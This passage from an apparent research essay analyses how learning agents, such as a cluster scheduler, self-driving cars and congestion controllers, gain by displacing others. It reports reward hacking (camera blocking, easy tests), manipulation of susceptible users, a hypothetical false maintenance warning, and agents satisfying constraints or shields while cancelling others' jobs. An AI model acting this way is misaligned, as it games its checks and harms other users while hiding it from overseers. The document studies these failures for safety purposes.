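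*Agent Incentives* also says that a variable has a response incentive when changes in it affect the agent's optimal decision. The administrators want the agent to respond to the load without controlling it. The agent reads the current load before acting, so it can no longer change it. The problem is that its action can affect the load one step later, which determines whether the job may run. Designers might cut that causal path, or train the agent so that it gains nothing through it, as in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022).

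### Having an incentive and acting on it

Incentive analysis assumes an agent competent enough to do what serves its goal. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this analysis descriptive, and adds that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem. The training algorithm can affect whether it does, even when the reward stays the same.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) were early to test this, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a system that recommends news can improve its accuracy by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. They call an incentive to cause such a shift present if doing so would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would pick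 up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. A learner pursues the incentive if it does behave that way. An incentive can be present but hidden, for instance because the learner never sees the later effects of its actions.

They built two very simple tests in which any learner that could detect the incentive ought to pursue it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. This increases the learner's expected squared error by at least 0.25 now but makes its task easier later, much as cancelling a job does.

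The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step. Cooperating reduces the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agents were supposed to ignore the next reward and defect.

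Standard algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. But with large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance to make the future easier, although each still learned with a discount factor of zero. The selection step could favour learners that had improved their own circumstances, because those learners scored better in the comparison.

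The failure could also occur without foresight. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test without any population, continuing to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so it tends to get good rewards after cooperating and credits them to the current action rather than the previous one. Setting γ to zero on the cluster would remove the incentive in theory, but an agent that often cancels jobs might still learn to associate cancelling with a light load.

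Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice went to the next occupant. This brought both tests close to normal, though with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Moving the learners did not work in their larger experiment, a simulated news recommender. In that experiment, population-based training improved accuracy faster and changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, usually ending with a single type. The simulated readers were designed to react to recommendations, so the experiment can't show how strong such effects are on a real news site. It does show that a change in training increased them without any change in the performance measure, though only in learners above 60% accuracy.

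### Foresight, exploration and what the agent can do

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies a forecaster whose predictions influence a yes-or-no outcome. The forecaster's expected squared error has two parts, the squared distance between the forecast and the true rate, and the unpredictability of the outcome itself. A forecaster that allows for its own influence can reduce the second part by pushing the rate towards 0 or 1. Suppose the rate would be 70% without any influence, and the forecast has a 30% weight in the final rate. The forecaster that minimises its error, tested on the population it has just influenced, then predicts 85%, which moves the rate to 74.5%. Its expected squared error falls from 0.210 to 0.201 because the outcome is more predictable, even though the forecast is further from the true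 rate.

When the population reacts only after the test, a forecaster that cares about a single period gains nothing from that reaction and predicts 70%. If it also cares about a second period, with a discount factor of 0.95, its first prediction rises to about 76%, and it starts to change what it is supposed to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that when predictions shape outcomes, accurate forecasting isn't enough for a good score and a good predictor also has to steer the outcomes.

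Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the path test to the same question in *MONA*. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every later state and reward in its task. Their method removes this incentive by scoring each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future.

In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world earns a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects the first block going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole for a second reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so the second reward would make up for as many as 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over a longer horizon learned to block the camera, while those that optimised one step at a time, with the overseer's guidance, did the task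 as intended.

The same team also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Models trained by either method tried this strategy during training, but only the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning adopted it. Discovering a strategy therefore isn't enough for a model to adopt it if training doesn't credit the early step with the later gain. This result comes from a fairly old model, which the researchers had prompted to start out as a bad programmer.

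Short horizons offer less protection when an agent can do everything in one step. An agent on the cluster could issue a single script that cancels Ana's job and starts its own, and the immediate reward would cover both actions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve single-step reward hacking.

Limited exploration can also make displacement more likely, because an agent that tries the cancel command early may never discover that waiting works nearly as well. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports something similar in grid worlds adapted for language models. The models were competent enough from the start to settle on locally rewarding strategies before they found the safe policy, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. Language models can also learn to exploit rare opportunities. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation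 and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest.

An agent that displaces others also doesn't learn what would have happened if it had waited. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* that predictors face a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, and the cluster agent faces a similar one. Suppose it believes that p is 0.1 when p is really 0.5, and the penalty for displacement is 2. It cancels jobs every time and gets 7.5, when it would have got 9.05 by waiting. Since it never waits, it never sees how quickly the load falls by itself, so its experience never corrects its estimate of p.

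## Why a safety constraint can reward displacement

The penalty needed to deter an agent from displacing others depends on how busy the cluster is, so the administrators would have to guess its size. Many engineers avoid the guess by using a constraint. They leave the reward alone, define a separate cost for whatever is unsafe, and limit that cost. On the cluster, the obvious choice is to limit load above the administrators' ceiling of 80. This constraint keeps the load down, but it can also lead an agent that would have crowded Ana's job to cancel it instead.

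### Reward with a limit on cost

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the formal name for the reinforcement-learning setting of states, actions and rewards. A CMDP adds a cost on each step and a limit, d. The problem is to find the policy that

maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[z₀ + γz₁ + γ²z₂ + …] ≤ d

where r is the reward on each step, z is the cost and E is the average over chance events. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe learning, describe this limit on expected discounted cost as the approach researchers use most. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

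*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed making constraints the standard way to express safety requirements. It argues that a designer using penalties can't work out before training which penalty corresponds to a given requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. A limit is easier to state because it is the requirement itself.

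### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price, λ (lambda), that training adjusts. The agent tries to maximise

discounted reward − λ × (discounted cost − d)

while the training program raises λ whenever the cost is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under d. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

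Suppose the cost on each step is max(0, total load − 80) and d is zero. As before, the others' load is 75, the finished job is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.95 and capacity frees up with probability 0.1 per step. The job takes one step, and cancelling takes one command, which has no penalty.

| Policy | Expected return | Expected cost | Score at price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at once, over the ceiling | 10 | 15 | 10 − 15λ |
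| Cancel 15 units of others' work, then run | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Wait for capacity, then run | 6.55 | 0 | 6.55 |

At the start of training, λ is zero and the agent scores highest by running its job at once. The total load reaches 95, which breaks the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.033, running at once scores less than 9.5 and the agent switches to cancelling. The cost drops to zero, λ stops rising, and training settles there. The algorithm has found the correct solution to the constrained problem, because cancelling has the highest reward of any policy with zero cost. Raising λ further wouldn't make waiting score higher than cancelling, because λ only penalizes cost and both policies have zero cost.

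In this example, the constraint gives the agent its reason to cancel Ana's job. Without the constraint, the agent would have run its job beside hers, which might have slowed hers down but could well have left it running. If the agent had been under the constraint but had no command for cancelling jobs, λ would have climbed to 0.23 and the agent would have started to wait.

Allowing a little overload doesn't stop the agent from cancelling jobs. With d at 3, the best policy runs over the ceiling one time in five and cancels the other four times. During training, λ hovers around 0.033, and the agent may swing between overloading the machine and cancelling jobs. Such oscillation is a known weakness of the method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and reports less oscillation with a better controller for the multiplier.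 On the cluster, a smoother controller would still lead the agent to the same policy, with fewer swings along the way.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) objects to limits above zero where any violation would be a catastrophe, since no amount of catastrophe is acceptable. It also notes that with a limit of zero the multiplier can only rise, so results depend heavily on its starting value. On the cluster, an agent whose multiplier starts above 0.033 would begin cancelling without ever overloading the machine.

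Obeying a safety constraint honestly can take away much of an agent's reward, which makes loopholes more valuable. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a common learning algorithm, with a version that enforces the constraint using a Lagrange multiplier, on 18 simulated robot tasks. The constrained version cut the excess cost to 2.6% of plain PPO's but earned only 24% of the return. The cluster agent, by contrast, gives up only 0.5 of its reward of 10, because it can pass most of the burden to Ana.

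### Charging for the lost work

The administrators can also limit other users' lost work, which is 135 unit-hours for Ana's nine-hour job. If that limit is zero, the agent can neither cancel the job nor run over the ceiling, so waiting becomes the best policy, at 6.55. A penalty just above about 0.022 per unit-hour of lost work is enough to make waiting beat cancelling, but the overload penalty now has to rise to 0.23, because the agent can no longer avoid overload with little loss of reward.

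It matters whether the two costs have separate limits. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all the safety requirements into one constraint, with a cost of 1 for any unsafe interaction. Suppose the administrators similarly assigned a cost of 1 to each unit of overload and each cancelled job, with a shared limit of 3. Losing Ana's nine hours of work would then count the same as one unit of overload for one step. The best policy would cancel her job in six cases out of seven and exceed the ceiling in the seventh.

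Measuring the loss is harder. A crude cost function might penalize the agent whenever the others' load falls, but load also falls when people's jobs finish. If the limits on overload and falling load were both zero, the agent could comply only if other people's jobs never finished, so it would have a reason to keep them running. This is similar to the controllers in reactive synthesis that made their own assumptions false. The cost therefore has to depend on why a job ended, so the state must record the reason.

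A scheduler's log can show which account cancelled a job. To measure the loss, the administrators also need to know when the job last saved its progress. If Ana's job did so an hour before the agent cancelled it, she has lost 15 unit-hours, not 135. For a job moved to the night, they need to know how long the delay was, and perhaps only the job's owner knows whether it matters. Some losses won't appear in the log as the agent's doing. If the agent sends a false warning about maintenance and Ana cancels her own job, the log shows that she cancelled it. To catch this, the administrators have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent, and many impact penalties are based on the same comparison.

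Ray and colleagues discuss a general form of this difficulty. Critics of constrained learning say that designers can misspecify the cost function just as they can the reward, so constraints merely move the alignment problem from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that people's judgements can help train cost functions, as they already do for reward functions. They also conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards. A rule against striking humans applies whatever a robot is building, and a rule against stopping other people's jobs would apply whatever the agent is computing.

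The transfer argument is a good reason to use one penalty for lost work across tasks instead of writing a new one for each. But human judgement helps only if the judges can see the loss. Someone who sees only a load of 80 and a finished job has no reason to mark the run as unsafe.

Recent work on reward hacking does not always address this gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a badly specified reward. It proposes a fix for the reward and assumes that any constraints are well specified, but on the cluster the constraint is the incomplete part. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) is closer to this case, because it defines safety hacking as producing an output that passes a learned safety test but violates the true constraint. Cancelling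 Ana's job fits that definition only if the true constraint protects her work; if the constraint covers only total load, the agent has complied with it.

### Displacement costs in robot benchmarks

Designers of simulated robot tasks have separated displacement from other kinds of harm. In Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray and colleagues released with their paper, a robot moves among obstacles that include vases, small blocks representing fragile objects. The benchmark penalizes the robot for touching or moving them. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this benchmark and kept the vases.

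Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* documentation page lists three costs for vases. The contact cost applies when the robot touches a vase, and the velocity cost applies when the robot makes one move at or above a set speed. The displacement cost applies once a vase has moved beyond a threshold, and it grows with the distance. When the robot drives away, the contact cost stops but the displacement cost continues, because the vase stays where the robot left it. On the cluster, a contact cost would apply when the agent issued the cancel command, while a displacement cost would apply for as long as Ana's job was missing.

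However, the displacement cost is off by default in the standard task that has vases. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the middle level of that task has one vase with no cost attached, and the hardest level has ten vases with only the contact and velocity costs switched on. Designers can change the cost formula, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page. The newer benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues has five main types of constraint, which cover hazards, speed, height, contact and boundaries, but not displacement.

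The default does little harm in the simulator, because a robot has to touch a vase to push it and so still incurs the contact cost. A cluster agent can displace a job without touching it, for example by raising its own priority so that the scheduler evicts Ana's job. It would incur no contact cost, and it would incur a displacement cost only if the designers had traced the eviction back to the agent.

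Moving things isn't always harmful. In Safety-Gymnasium's Push tasks, the robot earns reward for moving a box to a goal, and moving the box incurs no safety cost. The designer has to specify which objects the robot may move, just as the administrators have to specify which jobs the agent may stop.

These benchmarks also give robots few chances to remove a hazard instead of avoiding it. Hazards in Safety Gym are non-physical circles on the floor, and pillars don't move. A robot that scores well there has learned to go around obstacles, which is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it could remove them.

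### Blocking the action but not the preparation

Designers can block unsafe actions instead of penalizing them. An action mask removes forbidden actions from the list of options before the agent chooses. A shield lets the agent propose any action, checks the proposal against a safety rule, and substitutes a safe fallback if the proposal fails.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate shields with a train that must stop before a point e on the track, assigned by the network's scheduler. The train is at position x with speed v. It can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and it chooses again after at most T seconds. The shield permits acceleration only if

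x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The terms after x give the distance the train covers while accelerating and the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both at 1 metre per second squared and T at one second, the train may accelerate only if e is at least 241 metres ahead. Otherwise the shield applies the brakes.

The same shield on the cluster would block the agent's job while the others' load is above 60. The agent could then no longer run the job at once (the top row of the table), but it could still cancel or wait. It cancels 15 units of the others' load, which brings the load down to 60, and the shield lets the job run on the next step. The shield never has to override the agent, so its log would look like that of a well-behaved agent.

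Feng and colleagues prove that if a shielded system starts in a state that satisfies the model's assumptions, it stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a failure probability the designers choose in advance. This guarantee holds only in a "compatible environment". Compatibility requires, among other things, that the model allows whatever happens next in the real world whenever the shield approves an action.

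In the train example, the guarantee depends on a model in which e stays fixed while the train moves. Suppose the controller could message the scheduler and have another train held at a junction, which moved e further ahead. The model doesn't include that change, so the guarantee would no longer apply. The train might still stop in time, but the passengers on the other train would be delayed.

On the cluster, the compatibility requirement may not expose displacement. If the model records only the total load and allows jobs to finish at any time, it already permits a fall from 75 to 60, and the fall looks the same whether Ana's job finished or the agent killed it. The environment can then be compatible and the guarantee valid even if the agent killed Ana's job, because safety is defined only as a total load of at most 80.

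To protect her, the designers have to cover the earlier step as well. They could extend the safety rule to forbid the agent from ending another user's job without permission. The model must then predict which commands end jobs, including indirect ones such as deleting a job's working files, which a mask on the cancel command alone would not block. Wagner and colleagues note that shielding methods typically need accurate models of how the world behaves and can take a lot of computation to run.

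Feng and colleagues block one way an agent could get a more permissive safety check. Their shields become less restrictive as measurements reduce uncertainty about the environment, such as how well the brakes work. An agent that could see all the measurements and keep only the favourable ones could loosen the shield without justification. To prevent this, the part of the agent that decides how to use measurements has no access to their values. This stops the agent from selecting favourable evidence, but not from changing the world that the evidence describes.

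### A cleaning robot with a known loophole

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a cost aimed at the behaviour the designer wanted to prevent. A simulated robot operates on a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells and a disposal bin in another. It can move, vacuum up dirt, drop it in the bin, or cover it with a rug. It can carry only one unit of dirt at a time, and each episode lasts 40 steps.

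The proxy reward comes from a simple sensor that counts empty or covered cells. The true objective is the number of units of dirt delivered to the bin. Covering dirt improves the sensor reading without cleaning anything, so this is closer to altering the load meter than to cancelling jobs. Picking up dirt without delivering it also improves the reading.

Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered the dirt, reached the maximum sensor score of 24 every time, and delivered nothing. The other cleaned up the dirt, scored nearly as high on the sensor, with an average of 23.9, and delivered 3.6 units.

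Osei then trained a neural network on a single layout, using the sensor score with some extra guidance for navigation. After 500 episodes it finished with a sensor score of 23, two covered cells and no deliveries. For the constrained version, Osei added a penalty of 1 each time the robot covered dirt and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end, then multiplied these penalties by a fixed 2. Covering a cell raises the sensor score by 1 but adds a penalty of 2, so it is a net loss, leaving aside the navigation guidance. After 800 episodes the constrained agent also scored 23 on the sensor, but it had covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

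The most useful part of the paper is an exact accounting rule. Every unit of dirt that raises the sensor score ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands, so over an episode

gain in sensor score = units delivered + cost

If the designer stops the agent once its cost reaches a cap K, it follows that

units delivered ≥ gain in sensor score − K

in every episode, not just on average. With a gain of 3 and a cap of 1, for example, the robot must have delivered at least two units. The bound doesn't force the robot to do any work, however, since a robot that leaves all the dirt alone satisfies it with zero on both sides. Osei didn't test a hard cap either. The experiment used only the fixed penalty.

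The results are also weaker evidence for the penalty than they look. The constrained agent trained for 300 more episodes than the baseline, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, a bug overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the baseline. That suggests the demonstrations caused much of the increase in deliveries, perhaps because the robot would rarely have found the long route to the bin without them.

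The reported totals also contain two apparent discrepancies. Osei says the constrained agent abandoned no dirt, yet its accounts show a gain of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. With no covering, that cost can only be a unit the agent was still carrying at the end. The baseline's accounts show a gain of 2, but the sensor starts at 20 and the reported final score is 23. Neither undermines the accounting rule, which follows from how the grid works.

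Osei acknowledges that the experiment used one layout and that the agent hadn't learned to clean everything in time. The rule also depends on every unit having exactly one fate, which may not hold elsewhere.

A similar rule for the cluster would be valuable. Leaving aside newly submitted jobs, it would be

fall in others' load = units finished + units cancelled + units moved

If a cap kept the agent from cancelling or moving any work, a fall of 15 units would have to come from finished work, and the load reading would again be a good proxy. But the administrators would have to classify every unit as only one of finished, cancelled or moved. A job that the agent pauses at noon and resumes at midnight has been both moved and finished, and if it would have crashed at one o'clock anyway, the agent may have saved it.

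## Learned controllers that make other drivers, data flows and consumers yield

Cars, internet senders and electricity controllers often need room that other people are using. A car can change lanes only if there is a gap, a sender can speed up without causing losses only if the link has spare capacity, and a charger may start only if the local load is below a limit. Each can wait for room or make somebody else give way. Some researchers have designed cars to make others give way. Internet senders have often come to do this by accident, because developers trained them without competitors. Some engineers tolerate this behavior, knowing that their systems push others aside.

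### Cars that plan around other drivers' reactions

Merging onto a busy motorway requires a gap between two cars, much as the load rule on the cluster requires spare computing capacity. Human drivers often make their own gaps. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of research on the subject, describes a car that starts nudging into the next lane to make the cars there slow down.

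Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and stayed out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this makes the cars defensive, and that a car's actions affect other drivers whether or not its planner allows for it. They built the effect into the planner. Write x for the current state of the road, u_R for the car's planned actions and u_H for the human driver's. The car looks for the u_R that maximises

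R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where R_R is the car's reward and u_H* is the response the planner expects from the human. That response is roughly whatever maximises the human's own reward, R_H, given the car's plan:

u_H*(x, u_R) ≈ the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The researchers estimated R_H by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from people's behaviour to the reward they seem to be pursuing.

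Because u_H* depends on u_R, the planner can plan to make the human brake, much as STRIPS could plan to achieve a low load once an operator had it on its add list. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merges behind the human driver when the planner treats the human as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead, relying on the human to brake, when the planner includes the human's response.

Other manoeuvres emerged from the optimisation without anyone coding them by hand. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver to switch to a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. A user study suggested that the car could change how people drove in the intended ways. Influencing other drivers was part of the design, but the particular manoeuvres were not. The car found them by planning with a learned model of human drivers.

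The same method can also benefit other drivers. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) used it to arrange traffic more efficiently, but acknowledged that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver. To keep the problem manageable, each car considered its influence on only one human and treated everyone else's actions as fixed. Its plan would therefore not account for a driver further back who also had to brake.

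*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) made blocking an explicit technique. In its simulation, the autonomous car first tests how fast the human driver wants to go. If the driver wants to go fast, for instance above 23 metres per second, the car slows down in front of them near the widest gap in the next lane, and the driver moves over. In another scenario, the car merges first and then slows down to open a gap for the human. A rule against slowing down near other cars wouldn't distinguish the first manoeuvre, which displaces the driver, from the second, which helps them.

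### Finding the driver who will yield

More recent planners also learn about individual drivers as they go. Knaup, D'sa and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion*, studied traffic so dense that a car can't merge before its lane ends unless it interacts with the others. Waiting is therefore worth less and less as the lane runs out, as with the deadlines on the cluster. The car doesn't know which drivers are friendly, so it keeps a probability distribution b over each driver's characteristics θ and updates it after every step:

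b_new(θ) ∝ b_old(θ) × f(next state | current state, car's action, θ)

Here f is the probability of the car's latest observation given driver characteristics θ. Suppose the car's model gives a driver equal odds of being friendly or aggressive, and that a friendly driver slows down for a nudge 80% of the time and an aggressive one 20%. If the car nudges and the driver slows down, the probability that the driver is friendly rises from 50% to 80%. If the car stays put and both types would drive on in the same way, the probability stays at 50%. The planner accounts for what each action would reveal about the driver, which can favor probing. Knaup and colleagues tested it on small model cars, some driven by people.

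A planner like this tends to burden the drivers who are most willing to yield, because they offer the easiest gaps. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, likewise classify human driving styles in real time and use the expected cooperation to plan lane changes. Planning this way can make merging safer, since the car avoids cutting in front of somebody who won't brake. It also has something in common with the language models that learned to identify and manipulate the few susceptible users in their training.

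Learned merging policies sometimes yield instead of pushing in. In one simulated scenario in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a car is closing the gap that the learner needs, and the learner slows down, lets the car pass and then merges. In another scenario, the gap widens before the merge, but that alone doesn't show that the learner caused it.

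Unlike waiting on the cluster, waiting on the road can harm other people. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) reported complaints from passengers and other road users that Waymo's robotaxis hesitated too long when merging and sat for minutes behind badly parked vehicles. Waymo then made the cars more assertive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a senior director said this was "really necessary" to expand the service in San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) reported abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns, and also attributed the new style to a change in programming. Waymo chose to make the cars more assertive and presumably accepted that other drivers would sometimes have to yield,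 so the episode is weak evidence about what cars learn by themselves.

In the best large comparison, a higher proportion of automated vehicles than of human-driven ones was classed as cooperative, both when changing lanes and when another car moved in ahead. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, sorted vehicles in 7,636 real lane changes into cooperative and defective groups, using features such as how long the manoeuvre took and how sharply the car crossed the line. But Chung and colleagues warn that the dataset contains errors and present the study mainly as a method. Also, a slow, smooth lane change can still force the driver behind to brake.

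*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that planners based on game theory were making cars more aggressive, and proposed a formal way to include courtesy in planning.

### Senders that gain when others slow down

When two computers exchange data, the sender breaks it into packets and receives an acknowledgement for each one that arrives. Many senders may share a link, usually without knowing how many others there are. If they send more than the link can carry, packets first queue in a buffer, which causes delay, and are lost once the buffer is full. To avoid this, each sender adjusts its rate, which is called congestion control. Most traffic uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). Cubic, the default version in Linux, cuts its rate sharply after any loss. If all senders do this, they can share a link without a central scheduler.

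Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a sender called Aurora by reinforcement learning. Its reward is

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of packets sent. Other senders' throughput isn't in the formula.

A simplified example shows how a sender with this reward could gain by making Cubic yield. Suppose a link carries up to 300 packets per second, and a learned sender and a Cubic sender each send 150. The learned sender raises its rate to 180, so the total is 330 and one packet in eleven is lost. It now delivers about 164 packets per second, which adds 136 to its reward, but the packet loss subtracts 182. Leaving delay aside, its reward is 46 lower than before. If Cubic then drops to 105, the total falls to 285, the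 packet loss stops, and the learned sender's reward is 300 higher per interval than it was at 150. The learned sender has accepted a small drop in reward for a larger gain later, like an agent that cancels Ana's job when displacing it brings more reward than waiting.

Setting the discount factor γ to zero would remove that incentive, but it can also prevent the sender from learning a useful policy. Jay and colleagues found that Aurora failed to learn one with γ = 0, since some effects of sending too fast arrive later.

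Aurora trained alone on a simulated link, so it couldn't have learned in training to exploit the way Cubic slows down after packet loss. Jay and colleagues warned, but didn't test, that if it trained against TCP, "it might learn to occasionally cause packet loss" so that TCP would back off and free capacity. A sender can also displace others without such a strategy. Aurora's training links lost up to 5% of packets at random, so ignoring some losses was good policy there. On a shared link, a sender that ignores losses doesn't slow down when Cubic does.

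*Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024) tested Aurora against increasing numbers of Cubic flows on a 100 Mbps link. Aurora and BBR, a hand-designed algorithm, took 10 to 60 times Cubic's throughput. The paper introduced Astraea, a learned sender whose reward includes fairness, which shared acceptably with Cubic under the same conditions.

In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) then tested Astraea and its rivals more widely, with 6,270 flows in 404 hours of experiments. Buffer size mattered a great deal. The table compares one flow of each kind with the average of several Cubic flows that joined after it. The small buffer holds a fifth of the data needed to fill the path, and the large one holds four times the amount needed.

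| Sender | Origin | Its share relative to Cubic's, small buffer | The same, large buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Reinforcement learning on top of Cubic | Close to 100 times | Less than Cubic's |
| Sage | Learning from recordings of older algorithms | 1 to 100 times | Nearer to equal, but rising as more Cubic flows join |
| Astraea | Reinforcement learning with a reward for fairness | At least 10 times | Less than Cubic's |
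| BBRv3 | Human design | 2 to 3 times | More than with the small buffer |

Astraea yields in the large buffer because its reward also penalises delay. When Cubic fills the buffer, the delay grows and Astraea backs off. A small buffer adds hardly any delay, so Astraea gets little signal that it is crowding out other flows. The result also depends on the number of competitors. Against a single Cubic flow, the small buffer gave a more even split.

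Training for fairness helped Astraea flows share with each other. They divided a link almost evenly when the round trip took between 10 and 140 milliseconds, the range used in training, but at 200 milliseconds the first flow was very aggressive towards later ones. Sage's developers had rewarded sharing with Cubic, yet Sage took relatively more as more Cubic flows joined. Mazilu and colleagues suggest that Sage had learned to respond to pressure with aggression, since its training had included at most two Cubic flows. The displacement looks unintended for all these learned senders, and two of them did it despite attempts to prevent it. BBRv3 also displaces other flows, and people wrote its rules, so learning isn't necessary for displacement.

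### Taking capacity and using what others leave

A learned controller can get a larger share of a link without taking most of it from other flows. Mbrice and Liu (2026) measured both share and displacement in *Fair-Aurora*, a student project. In their simulator, Aurora got 3.03 megabits per second and Cubic got 0.32, a ratio of 9.5. Cubic's throughput was on average 24% lower than it would have been alone on the same link, which implies that Cubic alone would have reached only about 0.4 megabits per second. Most of Aurora's advantage therefore came from capacity that Cubic would have left idle, perhaps because Cubic performs badly under random losses.

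The links in Mazilu and colleagues' comparison had no random losses, and groups of Cubic flows could use most of such a link's capacity by themselves. So a ratio close to 100 on these links must come mostly from displacing Cubic traffic.

Mbrice and Liu also tried to make Aurora fairer. One version carried a penalty of

λ × max(0, own throughput − estimated fair share)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tuned it against another Aurora, using an index that is 1 when two flows get equal shares and 0.5 when one gets everything. The index rose from 0.81 to 0.88 as λ went from 0.5 to 2, then dropped to 0.64 at λ = 5. They suggest that the most heavily penalised sender may have learned to grab capacity during a head start, when it was alone and no penalty applied, and then held on to it. Two unmodified Auroras scored 0.90, however, so no version of the penalty improved on having none.

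Against Cubic, the version with λ at 2 did worse than plain Aurora. It reduced Cubic's throughput by 33% and got 13 times as much itself. Raising the coefficient on loss from 2,000 to 8,000 was simpler and worked better, cutting the throughput ratio to 5.2 and the reduction in Cubic's throughput to 12%. With the higher coefficient, the first interval of pushing in the simplified case above would leave the sender 591 worse off instead of 46, and the sender would need about two intervals of Cubic's retreat to recover that. These results come from one training run per version in a simplified simulator, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The failure of the penalty still fits the results for Astraea and Sage, because a sender that learns to be fair to one kind of competitor may not be fair to another.

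### Consumers who yield, and consumers who pretend to

Demand response openly and deliberately displaces or shifts electricity use, and the customers who yield have agreed to it. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) defines it as a reduction in customers' consumption from its expected level, in response to higher prices or incentive payments. According to Mainebiz's *How 3 Me. companies met with charges of market manipulation*, when too many people are drawing power at once, the grid operator calls on large users that have agreed to cut their use for a fee.

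An automatic controller can follow the same principle in a single building. Suppose the building has a limit of 50 kilowatts, the residents are using 45, and a car charger needs 11. The residents' load has to drop by 6 kilowatts before charging can start. The controller can wait until night, pause the water heaters of residents who have signed up to be paid for this, or raise the price for everyone by 20 pence per kilowatt-hour for two hours. If it raises the price, a resident who can postpone the laundry loses little, but one who needs 3 kilowatts of heating has to pay £1.20 more or go without heat.

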